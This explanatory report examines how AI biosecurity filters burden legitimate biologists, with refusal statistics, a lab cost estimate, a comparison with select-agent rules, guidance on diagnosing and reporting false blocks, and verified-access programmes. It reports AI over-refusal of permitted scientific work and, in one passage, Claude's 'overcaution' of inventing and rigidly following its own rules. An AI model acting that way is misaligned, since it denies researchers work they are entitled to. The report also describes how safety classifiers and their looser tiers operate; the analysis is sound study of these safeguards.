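Much depends on whether open models give the same help with dangerous work. A literature review about soap doesn't test that, and Anthropic maintains that Fable 5 could give an attacker help that is unavailable elsewhere. If open models are four months behind in the dangerous subjects too, a good filter on the best model delays attackers by roughly four months. That delay could be worthwhile if governments and companies use it to strengthen other defences, such as DNA order screening, which Wintermute and colleagues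 count among the layers that refusals cannot replace.

The delay may be least useful against the most capable attackers. Sørensen describes a 2026 threat assessment by Denmark's Centre for Biosecurity and Biopreparedness, which found that AI gives untrained people a limited advantage and competent people a significant one. Competent people are also best able to set up an open-weight model and check its answers, and no provider can monitor them once they do. Anthropic found the scientists it described in September by examining accounts on its own service, which it could not have done if the model had been running on someone else's computer.

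### Who bears the most

The losses are concentrated in a small group. According to Sørensen, the Danish centre estimates that up to 30,000 people worldwide hold a virology doctorate that qualifies them for advanced work with viruses. Claburn gives an estimate of 18 to 30 million Claude users. Even if all these virologists used Claude, they would make up less than 0.2% of its users.

Within that group, people without institutional backing seem to do worst. In the forum thread about Codex, a virologist in Taiwan describes paying for a personal account because the university has no budget for one. OpenAI's filter blocked the virologist's question about whether a cell's acidity changes while an enterovirus multiplies inside it. A doctoral student in immunology in the United States, also on a personal account, reports being "limited for half of my work". Both say that they could not get looser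 filters as individuals, and they have the burden of proving who they are as well as losing time to blocks. Both reports are anonymous, and "half" is an impression, but the pattern is plausible because a large university or drug company can negotiate access once for everybody.

Engineering work is also a bigger burden for small firms. If handling refusals takes 120 hours of programming, that is 24 hours per person in a firm of five and about 14 minutes per person in a firm of 500. Small firms are also less likely to have someone who can do the programming.

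Laboratories in poorer countries have more to lose from a block, because a model can partly replace expert colleagues, specialised software and computing staff that they cannot afford. The researcher whose Codex run stopped made this point about Brazil. In the Lassa case, people in Nigeria bear much of the harm from a slower vaccine because the disease threatens them, while a filter against biological weapons protects people everywhere. But poorer countries would suffer badly in an engineered pandemic, so they too gain from a filter that works.

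Students and clinicians probably lost a good deal in June and much less after the August update. The filter still blocks some clinical research, such as LatchBio's tasks on how a patient's genes affect the response to a drug. A doctor can usually look up this kind of information, but that takes time. If a block delays the research itself, the harm falls on patients, who will never know about the delay.

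Developers who build products on a model neither write the requests nor control the filter, but when the model wrongly refuses, customers see the failure in the developer's product. Sørensen gives the example of SpliceCraft, a free program for designing plasmids, the small rings of DNA that laboratories use to carry genes into cells, and says that tools like it "can no longer use frontier models". This account is second-hand, and Sørensen doesn't say how many requests were blocked or which models were involved. If it is right, the loss reaches every hobbyist and small laboratory that would have used the program with a frontier model, including people who never dealt with an AI company themselves.

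Professional biologists in the restricted fields who lack institutional access probably lose the most per person, especially those outside rich countries. This judgement rests on a few cases and some reasoning about fixed costs, and a survey could overturn it.

### An estimate for one laboratory

Consider an imaginary molecular biology laboratory with eight staff. Each gives an AI agent ten tasks a week for 45 weeks, which makes 3,600 tasks a year, and the laboratory also starts 100 overnight runs. An hour of staff time costs $60, including overheads. The hours lost in a year are

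N × s × r × t + R × u + E,

where N is the number of tasks, s the share of them in sensitive subjects, r the refusal rate for those subjects, t the time lost per refusal, R the number of halted overnight runs, u the staff time each one costs and E the hours of engineering.

| | Low case | High case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of tasks in sensitive subjects (s) | 10% | 50% |
| Refusal rate on those tasks (r) | 7% | 44% |
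| Refused tasks per year | 25 | 792 |
| Time to notice each refusal and resend the task | 5 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Extra checking of the weaker model's answer | None | 15 minutes |
| Overnight runs halted (R) | 1 | 22 |
| Staff time per halted run (u) | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| Engineering (E) | 8 hours | 120 hours |
| **Total time lost** | **11 hours** | **802 hours** |
| **Cost** | **About $700** | **About $48,000** |

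Only the refusal rates were measured. One is the lowest rate on routine tasks in Wintermute and colleagues' agent benchmark, and the other is the rate for GPT-5.5. Everything else, including the wage, is an assumption that a laboratory should replace with its own figures. The two cases differ by a factor of about 70, and roughly three quarters of the gap in hours comes from s, r and t. A laboratory that kept careful notes for two weeks would narrow the ranges for all three.

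Hardly anyone would notice the low case in a budget. The high case takes between 5% and 6% of the staff's working time, assuming a 40-hour week. The benchmark's highest refusal rate, 74%, would give a larger figure, but few laboratories would keep sending such tasks to a model that refused so many of them.

The losses in the high case might not last. Leaving the engineering aside, that laboratory loses about 15 hours a week. If it could move its sensitive work to an open-weight model with 100 hours of setup and testing, it would recover those 100 hours in about seven weeks, provided the new model was as good. A loss near $48,000 a year is therefore most likely where a laboratory cannot switch, for instance because its rules on patient data forbid it or no open model can do the work.

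The estimate leaves out missed deadlines and research that nobody attempts, and either could outweigh the rest. If a halted run makes the laboratory miss the deadline for a $500,000 grant that it had a one-in-five chance of winning, its expected loss is $100,000, about twice the high case. Science as a whole loses less, because the funder will give the money to someone else.

### The select-agent rules as a measured comparison

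No study seems to have measured how AI filters affect a whole field's output, but researchers have tried to measure the effect of an older set of security rules. Since 1997 the United States has regulated the shipping of the pathogens and toxins on its select agent list. After the anthrax letters of 2001, new laws extended the rules to anyone who possesses a listed agent and added background checks and security requirements.

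Elizabeth Casman and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University studied the laws' effects in a May 2010 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They compared publications on the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus before and after the laws, and used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules don't cover, as a control. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, gives the number of research papers per million dollars of funding.

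| Organism | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

The study's best-known result is that select-agent research became two to five times as expensive. Part of that rise also happened in the control, and dividing it out leaves a rise of about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

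Even these smaller figures probably include effects of more than the rules. Morse, who helped design the original regulations and so has some stake in them, points out that the study did not account for the kind of research, the price of laboratory animals, or the cost of working with them under high containment. Funding also surged after 2001, and new projects take time to produce papers. The total number of papers rose, so the study shows a loss of efficiency in a growing field, and it is uncertain how much of that loss was due to the rules.

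Interviews make it likely that the rules caused at least some of the loss. Grant reports in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that some scientists told Casman their work took twice as long because of the paperwork, and that research money was going on guards, walls and security cameras. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at a US Army laboratory, said clearance to enter its most secure area took about a month in 1998. By 2010, new staff needed six to nine months before they could work in any containment laboratory.

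Some of the harms people feared did not appear. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act* (2010) reports no mass exodus of American scientists and no sign that a few "gatekeeper" institutions had taken over the field. New researchers entered, though Morse notes that many did not stay.

The analogy with AI filters holds insofar as both measures burden many honest scientists to hinder very few attackers. In both cases, much of the burden is delay, which wouldn't show up in a count of scientists leaving the field.

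The comparison with the select-agent rules fails in other respects. A laboratory could not avoid those rules by changing suppliers, whereas a blocked user can try another AI model the same afternoon. The government publishes its list of agents, so a scientist knows in advance whether the rules apply, but AI companies describe only in outline what their models will refuse. The rules also slowed existing work, while an AI filter withholds a new tool and leaves the laboratory able to work as it did before the tool existed. For these reasons, nobody should apply the factors of 1.5 or 3.7 to AI.

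The study's method would apply to AI filters better than its result would. Researchers could compare a restricted field with an unrestricted one, as Casman's team did with *Klebsiella*, before and after a filter changes. Counting papers would be too slow, since Anthropic changed its biology filter after two months, but measuring completed analyses or hours per project might work.

In a survey of select-agent researchers from 2004 and 2005, more than 20% of respondents said the rules affected their ability to collaborate, and about 40% said they had to spend research money on security. In a later survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators still thought the government should regulate these agents. A survey about AI filters should follow these examples and ask scientists both how much the blocks hinder their work and whether they want the filters to exist, because a biologist who is angry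 about losing a night's work may still want them.

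## Recognising and reporting a false block

Some of these losses continue because nobody tells the provider about them. Reporting a block takes a few minutes, but it helps only if a filter caused the problem. An overloaded server, a spending limit or a rule set by the researcher's own employer can stop a session in much the same way, and the people who tune the filters can't fix any of those.

### Finding out what happened

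Developers who use Anthropic's API can usually tell from the response whether a classifier blocked their request. Each response has a stop reason field, which records why the model stopped writing. When a classifier blocks a request, Anthropic sets this field to "refusal" and normally adds a category, such as "bio" or "frontier_llm", and a one-sentence explanation. Some blocks don't fit a named category, so an empty category field doesn't rule out a classifier block.

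A model refusal has none of these marks. The main model writes it as ordinary text, with the same stop reason as any finished answer, so somebody has to read the text to notice the refusal. Technical failures come with an error number. Anthropic's *Claude API errors* lists 429 for a customer who has reached a usage or spending limit, 500 for a fault inside Anthropic's systems and 529 for an overloaded service.

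Ordinary monitoring software catches those failures but misses a classifier block. It checks the status code that a web service returns with every response, and a blocked request returns 200, the code for success. In a batch, where a customer submits many requests together, Anthropic labels a blocked item "succeeded". A laboratory could submit 1,000 requests overnight, see 1,000 successes in the morning, and only later discover that 300 contain no answer. Anthropic advises developers to log every refusal and every fallback answer separately and to set an alert for any gap between the two counts. The gap is the number of refused requests that no other model answered.

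A developer can detect a switch of model by checking the response field that names the model that answered. A list of attempts in the same response shows whether another model declined first. Anthropic's apps show a notice and label the answer with the model's name, but the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, according to the company's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. A user who misses the notice could therefore keep using the weaker model without realising it.

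Claude Code can label a policy block "API Error", which makes it look like a technical fault. ClawdBytes' *Claude Code's Phantom Policy Blocks Are Frustrating Developers* (2026) describes a user who got this label after asking for the help text of a small script. The rest of the message said that the request appeared to violate Anthropic's usage policy. Companies on Anthropic's enterprise plan can also set up their own checks on what staff send. Anthropic says that Claude Code shows those denials as an "API Error" too, with instructions from the company's administrators at the end. In that case, the administrators are the people to contact.

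Sometimes an answer is poor and no field explains why. In November 2026 Pietro Schirano, a developer, complained that Claude models "sabotage" machine-learning research at every stage. Pearl (2026) reports Anthropic's reply in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*. A spokesperson said the company does not degrade such answers when it serves them, but had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills in training, including kernel work (writing the low-level code that runs on AI chips). The spokesperson attributed some other complaints to "overcaution", in which Claude makes rules for itself during a long task and follows them too rigidly. Users can ask it to list those rules and remove them.

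Both explanations are plausible, but a user can't check the first, because a skill that Anthropic limited in training looks the same from outside as one the model never had. The user can confidently say that the response shows no block and no change of model. The complaint then belongs under model quality, and anyone tuning the classifier would find nothing to correct.

### The same diagnosis at OpenAI and Google

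OpenAI's signals for biology are harder to interpret. With GPT-5, its API returned the error code "invalid_prompt" for a biosecurity block. Alex's *Tracking ID Q_3X-BQ0 and Incident ID 690203503* reproduces the biosecurity message next to the one for a distillation block. Both have the same code, but the biosecurity message mentions information that may benefit or harm people, while the distillation message mentions a possible breach of the usage policy. A developer who logs only the code therefore can't tell the two blocks apart. OpenAI uses a separate code, "cyber_policy", for cybersecurity, according to its *Cybersecurity checks*.

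OpenAI returned these blocks as errors, so ordinary monitoring would detect them, though it might record them as badly formatted requests. A contributor to the forum thread *Why do models block normal requests as out-of-policy content?* points out that a refusal by the main model arrives as a normal response.

A long wait can also be a sign of the filter. OpenAI may hold back an answer while it runs another check, and if the answer fails, ChatGPT and Codex show a notice that the content isn't available. After an account sends many requests that look risky, OpenAI may run the extra checks on everything it sends for a while. OpenAI described this for two of its GPT-5.6 models, but it may also explain why a diabetes researcher in the forum thread on OpenAI's biology policies found that GPT-6 Astra paused on every turn of every conversation.

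OpenAI has also switched models without clear notice. In February 2026, a Codex subscriber noticed that the tool was slower and felt different, turned on its logs, and found GPT-5.2 in the model field. The subscriber's post, *Ask HN* (2026), links the change to cybersecurity checks. That fits OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, which says requests resembling security work might go to GPT-5.2 and that only an early test version of the command-line tool displayed a message about it. By the summer, OpenAI offered a button to retry with a faster model and promised that Codex would not use it to switch models silently.

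When Google blocks a request, the response contains a block reason and no answer. When it blocks an answer, it deletes the text and gives a finish reason such as "SAFETY". According to a reply in *FinishReason*, a thread on Google's developer forum, blocked requests return the success code 200, so error monitoring would miss them, as it does Anthropic's.

| Provider | Sign of a block in the API | How it identifies biology |
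| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Stop reason "refusal", status 200 | Category "bio" |
| OpenAI (GPT-5) | Error code "invalid_prompt" | Only in the wording of the message |
| Google | Block reason or finish reason, status 200 | No biology category |

Google's *Safety and content filters* describes adjustable filters for hate speech, harassment, sexual material and "dangerous content". A biology block would presumably fall under the last of these, or under the reason "OTHER". Google leaves these filters off by default on Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, so a developer who sees "SAFETY" should first check whether a colleague switched one on. An answer that breaks off may also have reached its length limit, which Google reports with a different finish reason.

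### Checking the request against the published rules

Once it is clear that a classifier blocked the request, the researcher should look up what the provider says the classifier is meant to block, to decide whether to report an error or object to a rule. The person who reads the report can correct an error by retraining the classifier, but an objection has to reach whoever writes the rules.

Anthropic publishes the most detail. Its list for Fable models includes virology, toxicology, molecular design and drug design, and, in AI research, kernels for certain non-standard chips. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5.5 has biology filters similar to Fable 5's, while Opus 5 has no fallback for biology or frontier AI development. A block on the same virology question can therefore be intended on Opus 5.5 but appear to be a mistake on Opus 5.

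Opus 5.5's refusal of the question about saponin, the plant compound that bursts human cells in a patient's sample, is a hard case. The nearest subject on Anthropic's list is toxicology, because saponin damages cell membranes. But the question was about preparing a sample for sequencing, which nobody would normally call toxicology. It would be fair to report the refusal as a probable error and mention the doubt.

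OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* says that the company gives the general public high-level insights but withholds step-by-step instructions and help with troubleshooting laboratory work. By that description, OpenAI probably intends to block requests for protocols. The Taiwanese virologist asked for a fact about acidity in infected cells, so that block looks like a false positive.

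The researcher should also check any files, search results and stored memory that the model read, since these can set off the filter. A colleague's success with the same question proves little, because the result may depend on who is asking. Anthropic says that its work on the Opus filters includes "factoring in a range of account trust signals".

One well-documented block is enough evidence for a report, and repeating the request can make matters worse. At OpenAI, further requests that look risky can prolong the extra checks on an account, and Anthropic charges for some blocked requests.

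### What to put in the report

The request ID is the most important part of a report because the provider can use it to find the exact exchange. Anthropic includes one with every API response. Customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud may get two, and Anthropic's support staff need the one issued by Anthropic. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* asks for the request ID if there is one, the exact safety message, the model, the product, the date and time with the time zone, and a short description of the task with sensitive details removed. The same list works for any provider, plus the category if the response includes one.

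The description should explain the purpose in words that a reader outside the field can follow. For a case like the saponin question, it might read:

> Claude Opus 5.5 blocked my API request on 3 December 2026 at 14:20 UTC, before producing any output. The category was "bio" and the request ID is attached. I work in a hospital sequencing laboratory and had asked for a literature review on removing human DNA from patient samples. The model had read two published papers and no sequence files. I think the block is an error, because the task is sample preparation and involves no virology or molecular design. If you count it as toxicology, please treat this as an objection to the rule.

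A feedback button may send the conversation along with the comment, which could expose patient records, unpublished sequences or a partner's trade secrets, so researchers should check what it sends before they press it. OpenAI tells users to leave passwords and proprietary data out of support requests. Anthropic lets an organisation's administrators switch off the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for everyone, so an employer may already have removed them.

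Public posts about a false block need more care than private reports. Someone who believes that a block was a mistake may be wrong, and posting the full request would then spread the material that the filter was meant to contain. Even harmless examples, if there are enough of them, can help an attacker work out what the filter blocks and what it allows. A public report can give the model, date, category and general subject, and leave the prompt, the files and any partial answer for the provider's private channel. This makes the complaint harder for outsiders to check, but in biology the reduced risk is usually worth it. Requests about ordinary machine-learning code carry less risk, and posting them in full is often reasonable.

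### Where to send it

None of the usual reporting channels guarantees that a blocked answer will be released. At most, a report can get an account restriction lifted or help improve a later version of the filter.

| Channel | Who reads it | Does anyone answer? | What it can change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feedback button or command | The provider | No reply promised | Later tuning of the filter |
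| Customer support | Staff or a chatbot | Often, but not always a person | Some limits on an account |
| Account appeal | The provider's safety or review staff | Yes, sometimes slowly | Bans and warnings |
| Public issue tracker | Other users and some of the provider's engineers | Sometimes | Software bugs and later tuning |
| Forum or social media | Other users, journalists, occasionally a spokesperson | Unpredictably | Rarely, a policy |

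The feedback tools are the natural way to report a single block. In June 2026, ClaudeDevs, Anthropic's account for developers on X, told users to run the /feedback command in Claude Code or click thumbs-down on the fallback in the apps (*Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*). It said the reports help tune the classifiers. OpenAI likewise says that a thumbs-down helps improve its systems, but warns that it does not immediately remove the extra checks on an account.

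When a clearly harmless request keeps getting blocked, OpenAI directs users to its support staff. The virologist in Taiwan tried the help centre and got a chatbot that kept returning to setting up a workspace and applying for trusted access. That is one person's experience, but it is a bad sign for researchers without an institutional account, because they have no account manager to call.

Appeals are mostly for people who have lost an account or received a warning. ClaudeDevs also mentioned an appeal form for blocked API requests, but the page it linked to, Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, now covers only bans, warnings and organisations on hold. Anthropic's safeguards team reviews appeals, and according to the page, replies are taking longer than normal.

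A warning from OpenAI needs a quick response. OpenAI's *Safety checks* says that an organisation whose requests repeatedly reach a high risk level gets an error and an email. If such requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to GPT-5. The warning email includes an appeal link. Developers can attach an identifier to each of their users so that OpenAI can block one person instead of the whole organisation. However, OpenAI says it currently cannot unblock an individual identifier, so a scientist it blocks by mistake has no obvious remedy.

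Engineers sometimes reply to reports on public trackers. According to *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (2026), an OpenAI engineer confirmed on one tracker that reports of false positives in cybersecurity are used directly to train the classifier. Forums run by other companies are less useful. In *We are unable to complete this request because it was blocked*, a user of the programming tool Cursor posted a blocked request on its forum and was told that the message came from Anthropic's safety systems.

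OpenAI may also look at a block that nobody reports. In biology, a blocked answer triggers an automated review and, when needed, a human one. The review is meant to catch misuse, though, and OpenAI doesn't say that it corrects mistaken blocks as a result.

### Whether reports change anything

Changes in a filter are hard to trace to users' reports. The researcher whose overnight Codex run stopped in August 2026 had described essentially the same problem on OpenAI's forum about a year earlier. OpenAI might have fixed the first fault and introduced another, but the researcher saw no benefit from the earlier report.

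Anthropic's August revision is a better outcome, and experts in the subject commented on the new rules before the company retrained the classifier. Anthropic also asked users to keep sending feedback. Reports from June may well have shown it which rules to rewrite, but it hasn't said how many it used. The experts could comment on the rules themselves, which users can't do by clicking a thumbs-down button. A scientific society might get a similar opportunity if it collected well-documented cases from its members and submitted them together.

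Public anger got the fastest response. Anthropic dropped its hidden safeguard on AI research within two days of Fable 5's release, after well-known researchers objected. In November, the company's spokesperson replied to Schirano the day after the complaint was posted. A doctoral student with a few dozen followers probably can't expect either result.

### What complaint counts can and cannot show

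After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, complaints about false blocks rose sharply. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* says the filter flagged ordinary software conversations, computational structural biology and cybersecurity teaching material. In independent tests that May, Weidener and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 refused benign prompts more than twice as often as Opus 4.6.

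So a sudden rise in complaints can be a useful alarm. It is a poor measure of the error rate, because the number of complaints is roughly

W × s × f,

where W is the number of wrongful blocks, s the share that users notice and f the share of those that somebody reports. If 10,000 wrongful blocks occur, users notice half and report 1% of those, the provider receives 50 complaints. Should a news story then raise the reporting share to 3%, complaints triple to 150 although the filter is exactly the same. If users give up on the model instead, complaints fall for the wrong reason.

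The count also depends on what people think they are reporting. Pearl notes that screenshots of the outdated Fable 5 system card circulated during the November complaints, so some users may have blamed a safeguard that Anthropic had withdrawn in June. Others report intended blocks as mistakes, which makes the classifier look less accurate than it is.

Public trackers have their own problems. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks "Hello" in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* lists several entries from Claude Code's tracker, numbered between 66587 and 67062. The tracker numbers every kind of issue in one sequence, so the gap between these numbers doesn't show how many false blocks occurred. One entry concerns help with editing a security specialist's CV, and another is a request to allow Fable 5 for laboratory management software. Somebody would have to read each entry, remove duplicates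 and separate errors from objections before the total was of much use.

Figures on account appeals don't fill the gap either. No AI Lockout, a campaign against account bans, points out that Anthropic publishes its numbers of bans, appeals and overturned appeals. These figures leave out someone whose vaccine question goes to a weaker model, because that person has not lost an account.

### Legal rights to an explanation or appeal

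No law appears to give users a clear right to have a single blocked request explained or reviewed. The European Union comes closest. Its General Data Protection Regulation lets people contest a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One blocked request is unlikely to qualify, though losing an account needed for work might. The EU's AI Act includes a right to an explanation, but only for certain decisions based on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. A chatbot's safety filter is not normally classed as high-risk.

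The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to give reasons when they restrict that content or suspend an account, and larger online platforms must also handle complaints. These rules probably do not cover a chatbot that declines to answer, because they were written for material that users store or publish. The United States seems to have no general equivalent, so users there depend mainly on the provider's terms and goodwill. A laboratory that negotiates its own contract could ask for a named contact and a deadline for replies about blocked work, which would probably help it more than the Act would.

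## Applying for verified access

Reporting a false block may help a provider correct its classifier, but it doesn't help a virologist whose requests the provider blocks on purpose. AI companies offer such users verified access, which loosens the filters once the company has checked their identity and work. OpenAI and Anthropic both have these programmes in biology and deal mainly with organisations.

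### Why checking people can help

Checking the sender gives the provider evidence of purpose that the text of a request often can't.

Suppose, as in the earlier calculation about the safety margin, that a provider blocks any request with more than a one-in-a-million chance of belonging to a weapons effort, and that one in 100,000 people who send virology requests is an attacker. The provider would block them all. Now suppose that all of them apply for access, and reviewers approve 90% of the honest applicants and 1% of the attackers. The odds that an approved user is an attacker are then about

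(1 / 100,000) × (0.01 / 0.90) = 1 / 9,000,000,

and the provider can answer.

This only works if reviewers can recognise attackers. If they approved 45% of attackers, the odds would fall only to one in 200,000, and the provider would keep blocking. That is a serious worry, because the users in Anthropic's September misuse cases were working scientists, and some could presumably have produced a staff card and a list of publications. Identity checks are good at keeping out impostors and amateurs, but to catch anyone else, the provider has to look at the institution, its funders and the planned use of the results.

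The same arithmetic is bad news for honest scientists who fail the check or never apply. In the first example, the group without access still has 99% of the attackers but only 10% of the honest users, so about one in 10,000 of its members is an attacker, ten times the original share. A provider that followed this logic would make its public filter stricter once the approved scientists had moved to verified access. Anthropic has so far done the opposite, loosening its public biology filter in August.

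### Anthropic's programme for life scientists

When Anthropic revised that filter on 7 August 2026, it promised professional biologists a separate route to its best models. By 27 August it had enrolled the first participants in a programme it was setting up with the US government, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, but it did not say how many. The Life Sciences Verification Program now offers life science professionals the Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with filters that Anthropic calls "more permissive for biology-related work".

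The looser filters probably help a biologist more than the stronger model does. Anthropic reports on the Mythos product page that in a test of designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5 without its safeguards scored 82.6%. The public version of Opus 5.5 has biology filters much like Fable's, so an outsider can't get that 82.6% either. In a broader test of scientific work by agents, Mythos 5.2 scored only 0.7 points higher than Fable 5.2 with its public filters on, so scientists outside the blocked subjects would gain very little from applying.

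Anthropic keeps everything users send to Mythos-class models, and everything the models write back, for 30 days. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the rule dates from 9 June 2026 and applies on every platform. It changes nothing for people on personal plans, whose data Anthropic already kept, but it affects any hospital or drug company whose contract says that Anthropic will store nothing. Anthropic is developing a system that would let it monitor data held in the customer's own infrastructure. Until that is ready, eligible cybersecurity customers with a no-storage contract can keep those terms for Mythos 5.2. The product page mentions no such exception for life scientists, so a laboratory should ask Anthropic before promising a partner that nobody will store the partner's data.

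On that page, Anthropic invites life scientists to apply but doesn't list the evidence they need or say how long a decision takes.

Two of Anthropic's other offers to scientists do not lift the biology filters, though they are easy to mistake for verified access. The head of a laboratory at an academic or nonprofit institution can get free or discounted subscriptions for the whole group once Anthropic has verified that person's position. Any researcher can apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project. In August, Anthropic said that biologists and chemists would "still be limited to our Opus-class models", so it could verify that someone runs a virology laboratory and still block that person's requests for help with the work.

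### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI has one route that loosens the filters on its ordinary models and another that gives access to its specialist biology model. The application form for the first, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, gives no launch date, but by August 2026 Codex was directing blocked researchers to Trusted Access.

Only organisations can apply. OpenAI checks the applicant's identity, their connection to the organisation and their authority to apply on its behalf. The research has to fit the organisation's mission, and OpenAI can ask for more documents at any time, including after approval. Permitted work includes vaccine and drug development, genomics, public health and supervised teaching, but approval covers only the activities that the organisation described in its application. A laboratory that was approved for diagnostics and then moved into vaccines would have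 to tell OpenAI.

The contract terms are more demanding than the application form. OpenAI asks the customer to confirm that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff, and a named person who monitors how people use the access. The controls might include background checks and dividing privileged roles so that no one person holds them all. The customer must report any suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. OpenAI can end the access without a refund, and if a breach of the terms harms a third party, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs. Government bodies are exempt from covering those costs if the law forbids them to accept that duty, which may help some public universities.

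A large drug company already has most of this in place. A start-up with three employees can hardly divide duties between people. A university researcher will need the legal office to agree to the promise about costs, which could easily take longer than OpenAI's review.

Approval doesn't remove every restriction. OpenAI's *Life science research special access program* says that approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but that the company still blocks help with weaponisation. OpenAI admits there that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". That page limits access to select institutions that already have a service agreement, but the Trusted Access form lets organisations without one accept OpenAI's standard agreement.

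OpenAI released its specialist model, GPT-Rosalind, in April 2026 to qualified customers in the United States (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*). Organisations with an Enterprise or Business agreement can request it, and laboratories at US universities have their own academic plan (OpenAI, *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*). Buying a subscription isn't enough to get access, because the release is limited. OpenAI's *Request access* says that organisations OpenAI turns down may become eligible later.

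OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* also provides free use of GPT-Rosalind for defensive projects, such as tracking outbreaks or developing medical countermeasures. The Nigerian laboratory's Lassa vaccine seems to fit that description. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* extends access to selected US government and allied partners as well, arguing that frontier AI should favour people who defend against biological threats.

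What Google offers is less clear. Any developer can adjust Google's content filters without an identity check. A biologist whose work Gemini blocks should ask Google directly about vetted access. Fewer biologists may need it, since Gemini 3.1 Pro seldom refused harmless requests in the public benchmarks.

### The cybersecurity programme

Anthropic has published much more about how it vets security specialists. Their work raises the same difficulty, because finding a flaw in software is the first step to both fixing and exploiting it. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, sets out three tiers: Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. An organisation applies once, describes its security work and confirms that it meets the security conditions. Anthropic places it in the highest tier it qualifies for. The company aims to reply within seven business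 days, though the reply may be a request for more information. Customers who use Claude through another company's cloud wait about five more business days for access to Mythos.

| Route | Models | Who can apply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, life sciences | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet | Life science professionals, with Mythos 5.2 going to vetted organisations |
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for biology | OpenAI's main models | Organisations |
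| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | Specialist biology model | Organisations with a business agreement, US university laboratories |
| Anthropic, cyber, Defense Access | Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and later models | Organisations, and individuals on a paid plan |
| Anthropic, cyber, Red Team Access | The same | Organisations |
| Anthropic, cyber, Specialized Access | The same | Organisations, after a review with the US government |

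Individuals can get only Defense Access, and people on free accounts can't get any access. An independent researcher who hunts for software bugs can still apply from a personal account, which the immunology student who complained on OpenAI's forum could not do. Anthropic may allow this because independent researchers find many of the flaws in widely used software, and because a cyberattack is usually easier to recover from than an epidemic.

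The conditions are strict even in the lowest tier. Customers with Defense Access have until 15 December 2026 to adopt phishing-resistant login and stop using API keys, the long passwords that programs use to connect to the model. Until then, every key expires after seven days. The rule makes sense because a stolen key would give a criminal access to the model with looser filters, but a small team may need days to rebuild its software to comply.

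Anthropic also says it may turn down an organisation whose identity it cannot confirm. It considers the risk that someone could divert the access or that a government could compel the organisation to hand it over, and it is more cautious about groups that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These criteria address the danger that an honest scientist's employer or government has other plans for the work, which an identity check would miss. They also mean that a scientist can be refused access because of the country they work in.

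### Who is left out

The clearest accounts of exclusion come from the Trusted Access thread on OpenAI's forum. One person wanted ChatGPT to proofread a finished manuscript, kept getting blocked, and found that registering was "of no help" for an individual researcher. Another wrote that paying for a personal account is the most common arrangement in the life sciences, and that biology "is being monopolized". Nobody in the thread describes being approved, but people who get access have little reason to join a thread of complaints. Without approval rates from the companies, we can't tell how typical these experiences are.

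Two of the excluded researchers proposed remedies. The virologist in Taiwan suggested that OpenAI accept a staff card, an institutional email address or a web page as proof. The student suggested a yearly review of transcripts, grant numbers and publications, along with a background check, which the student admitted would be easy only for US citizens. Either scheme would establish that someone is a real scientist, probably better than a company's word about its staff would. But neither provides a colleague who notices misuse and reports it within a day, which is much of what OpenAI gets by dealing with institutions.

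A limited tier for individuals, like Defense Access, looks like a reasonable compromise. It could cover immunology, cell biology and routine questions about viruses, and leave virus engineering to supervised laboratories. Few people in the thread seem to have wanted more.

Access also depends on where a scientist works. The researcher who started the thread hoped that GPT-Rosalind would help scientists in Brazil, but its academic plan is for US universities, so a Brazilian laboratory would need a business agreement and a place in a limited release. The virologist in Taiwan might do better with Trusted Access, since a university can apply without already being a customer. Someone with authority would still have to sign, and the university would have to pay for the account.

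Approval may not reach the software that scientists use. In the cybersecurity programme, Anthropic covers work on an organisation's own systems and requires separate approval for services to clients. It isn't yet reviewing applications for products that customers operate themselves. If the biology programme has a similar rule, the makers of a free plasmid-design program such as SpliceCraft could not pass their access on to users. Anthropic has partly solved this problem in cybersecurity by letting approved users link their status to some outside tools, so the toolmaker doesn't need clearance for everybody. The same arrangement in biology would help a verified biologist who uses SpliceCraft, but not a hobbyist.

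Even with these gaps, verification is better than blocking all professional virology or opening it to everyone. Applicants bear the burden, especially those with the least administrative help. Providers could reduce it by publishing their criteria and approval rates, letting rejected applicants appeal, and recognising checks that a funder or biosafety committee has already made.

### AI researchers

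Neither of Anthropic's programmes is for AI research. Anthropic says the safeguards on Mythos 5.1 are "specifically designed" to support cybersecurity and the life sciences, so a machine-learning group has no reason to expect approval to lift the filters on frontier model development or on requests for the model's reasoning.

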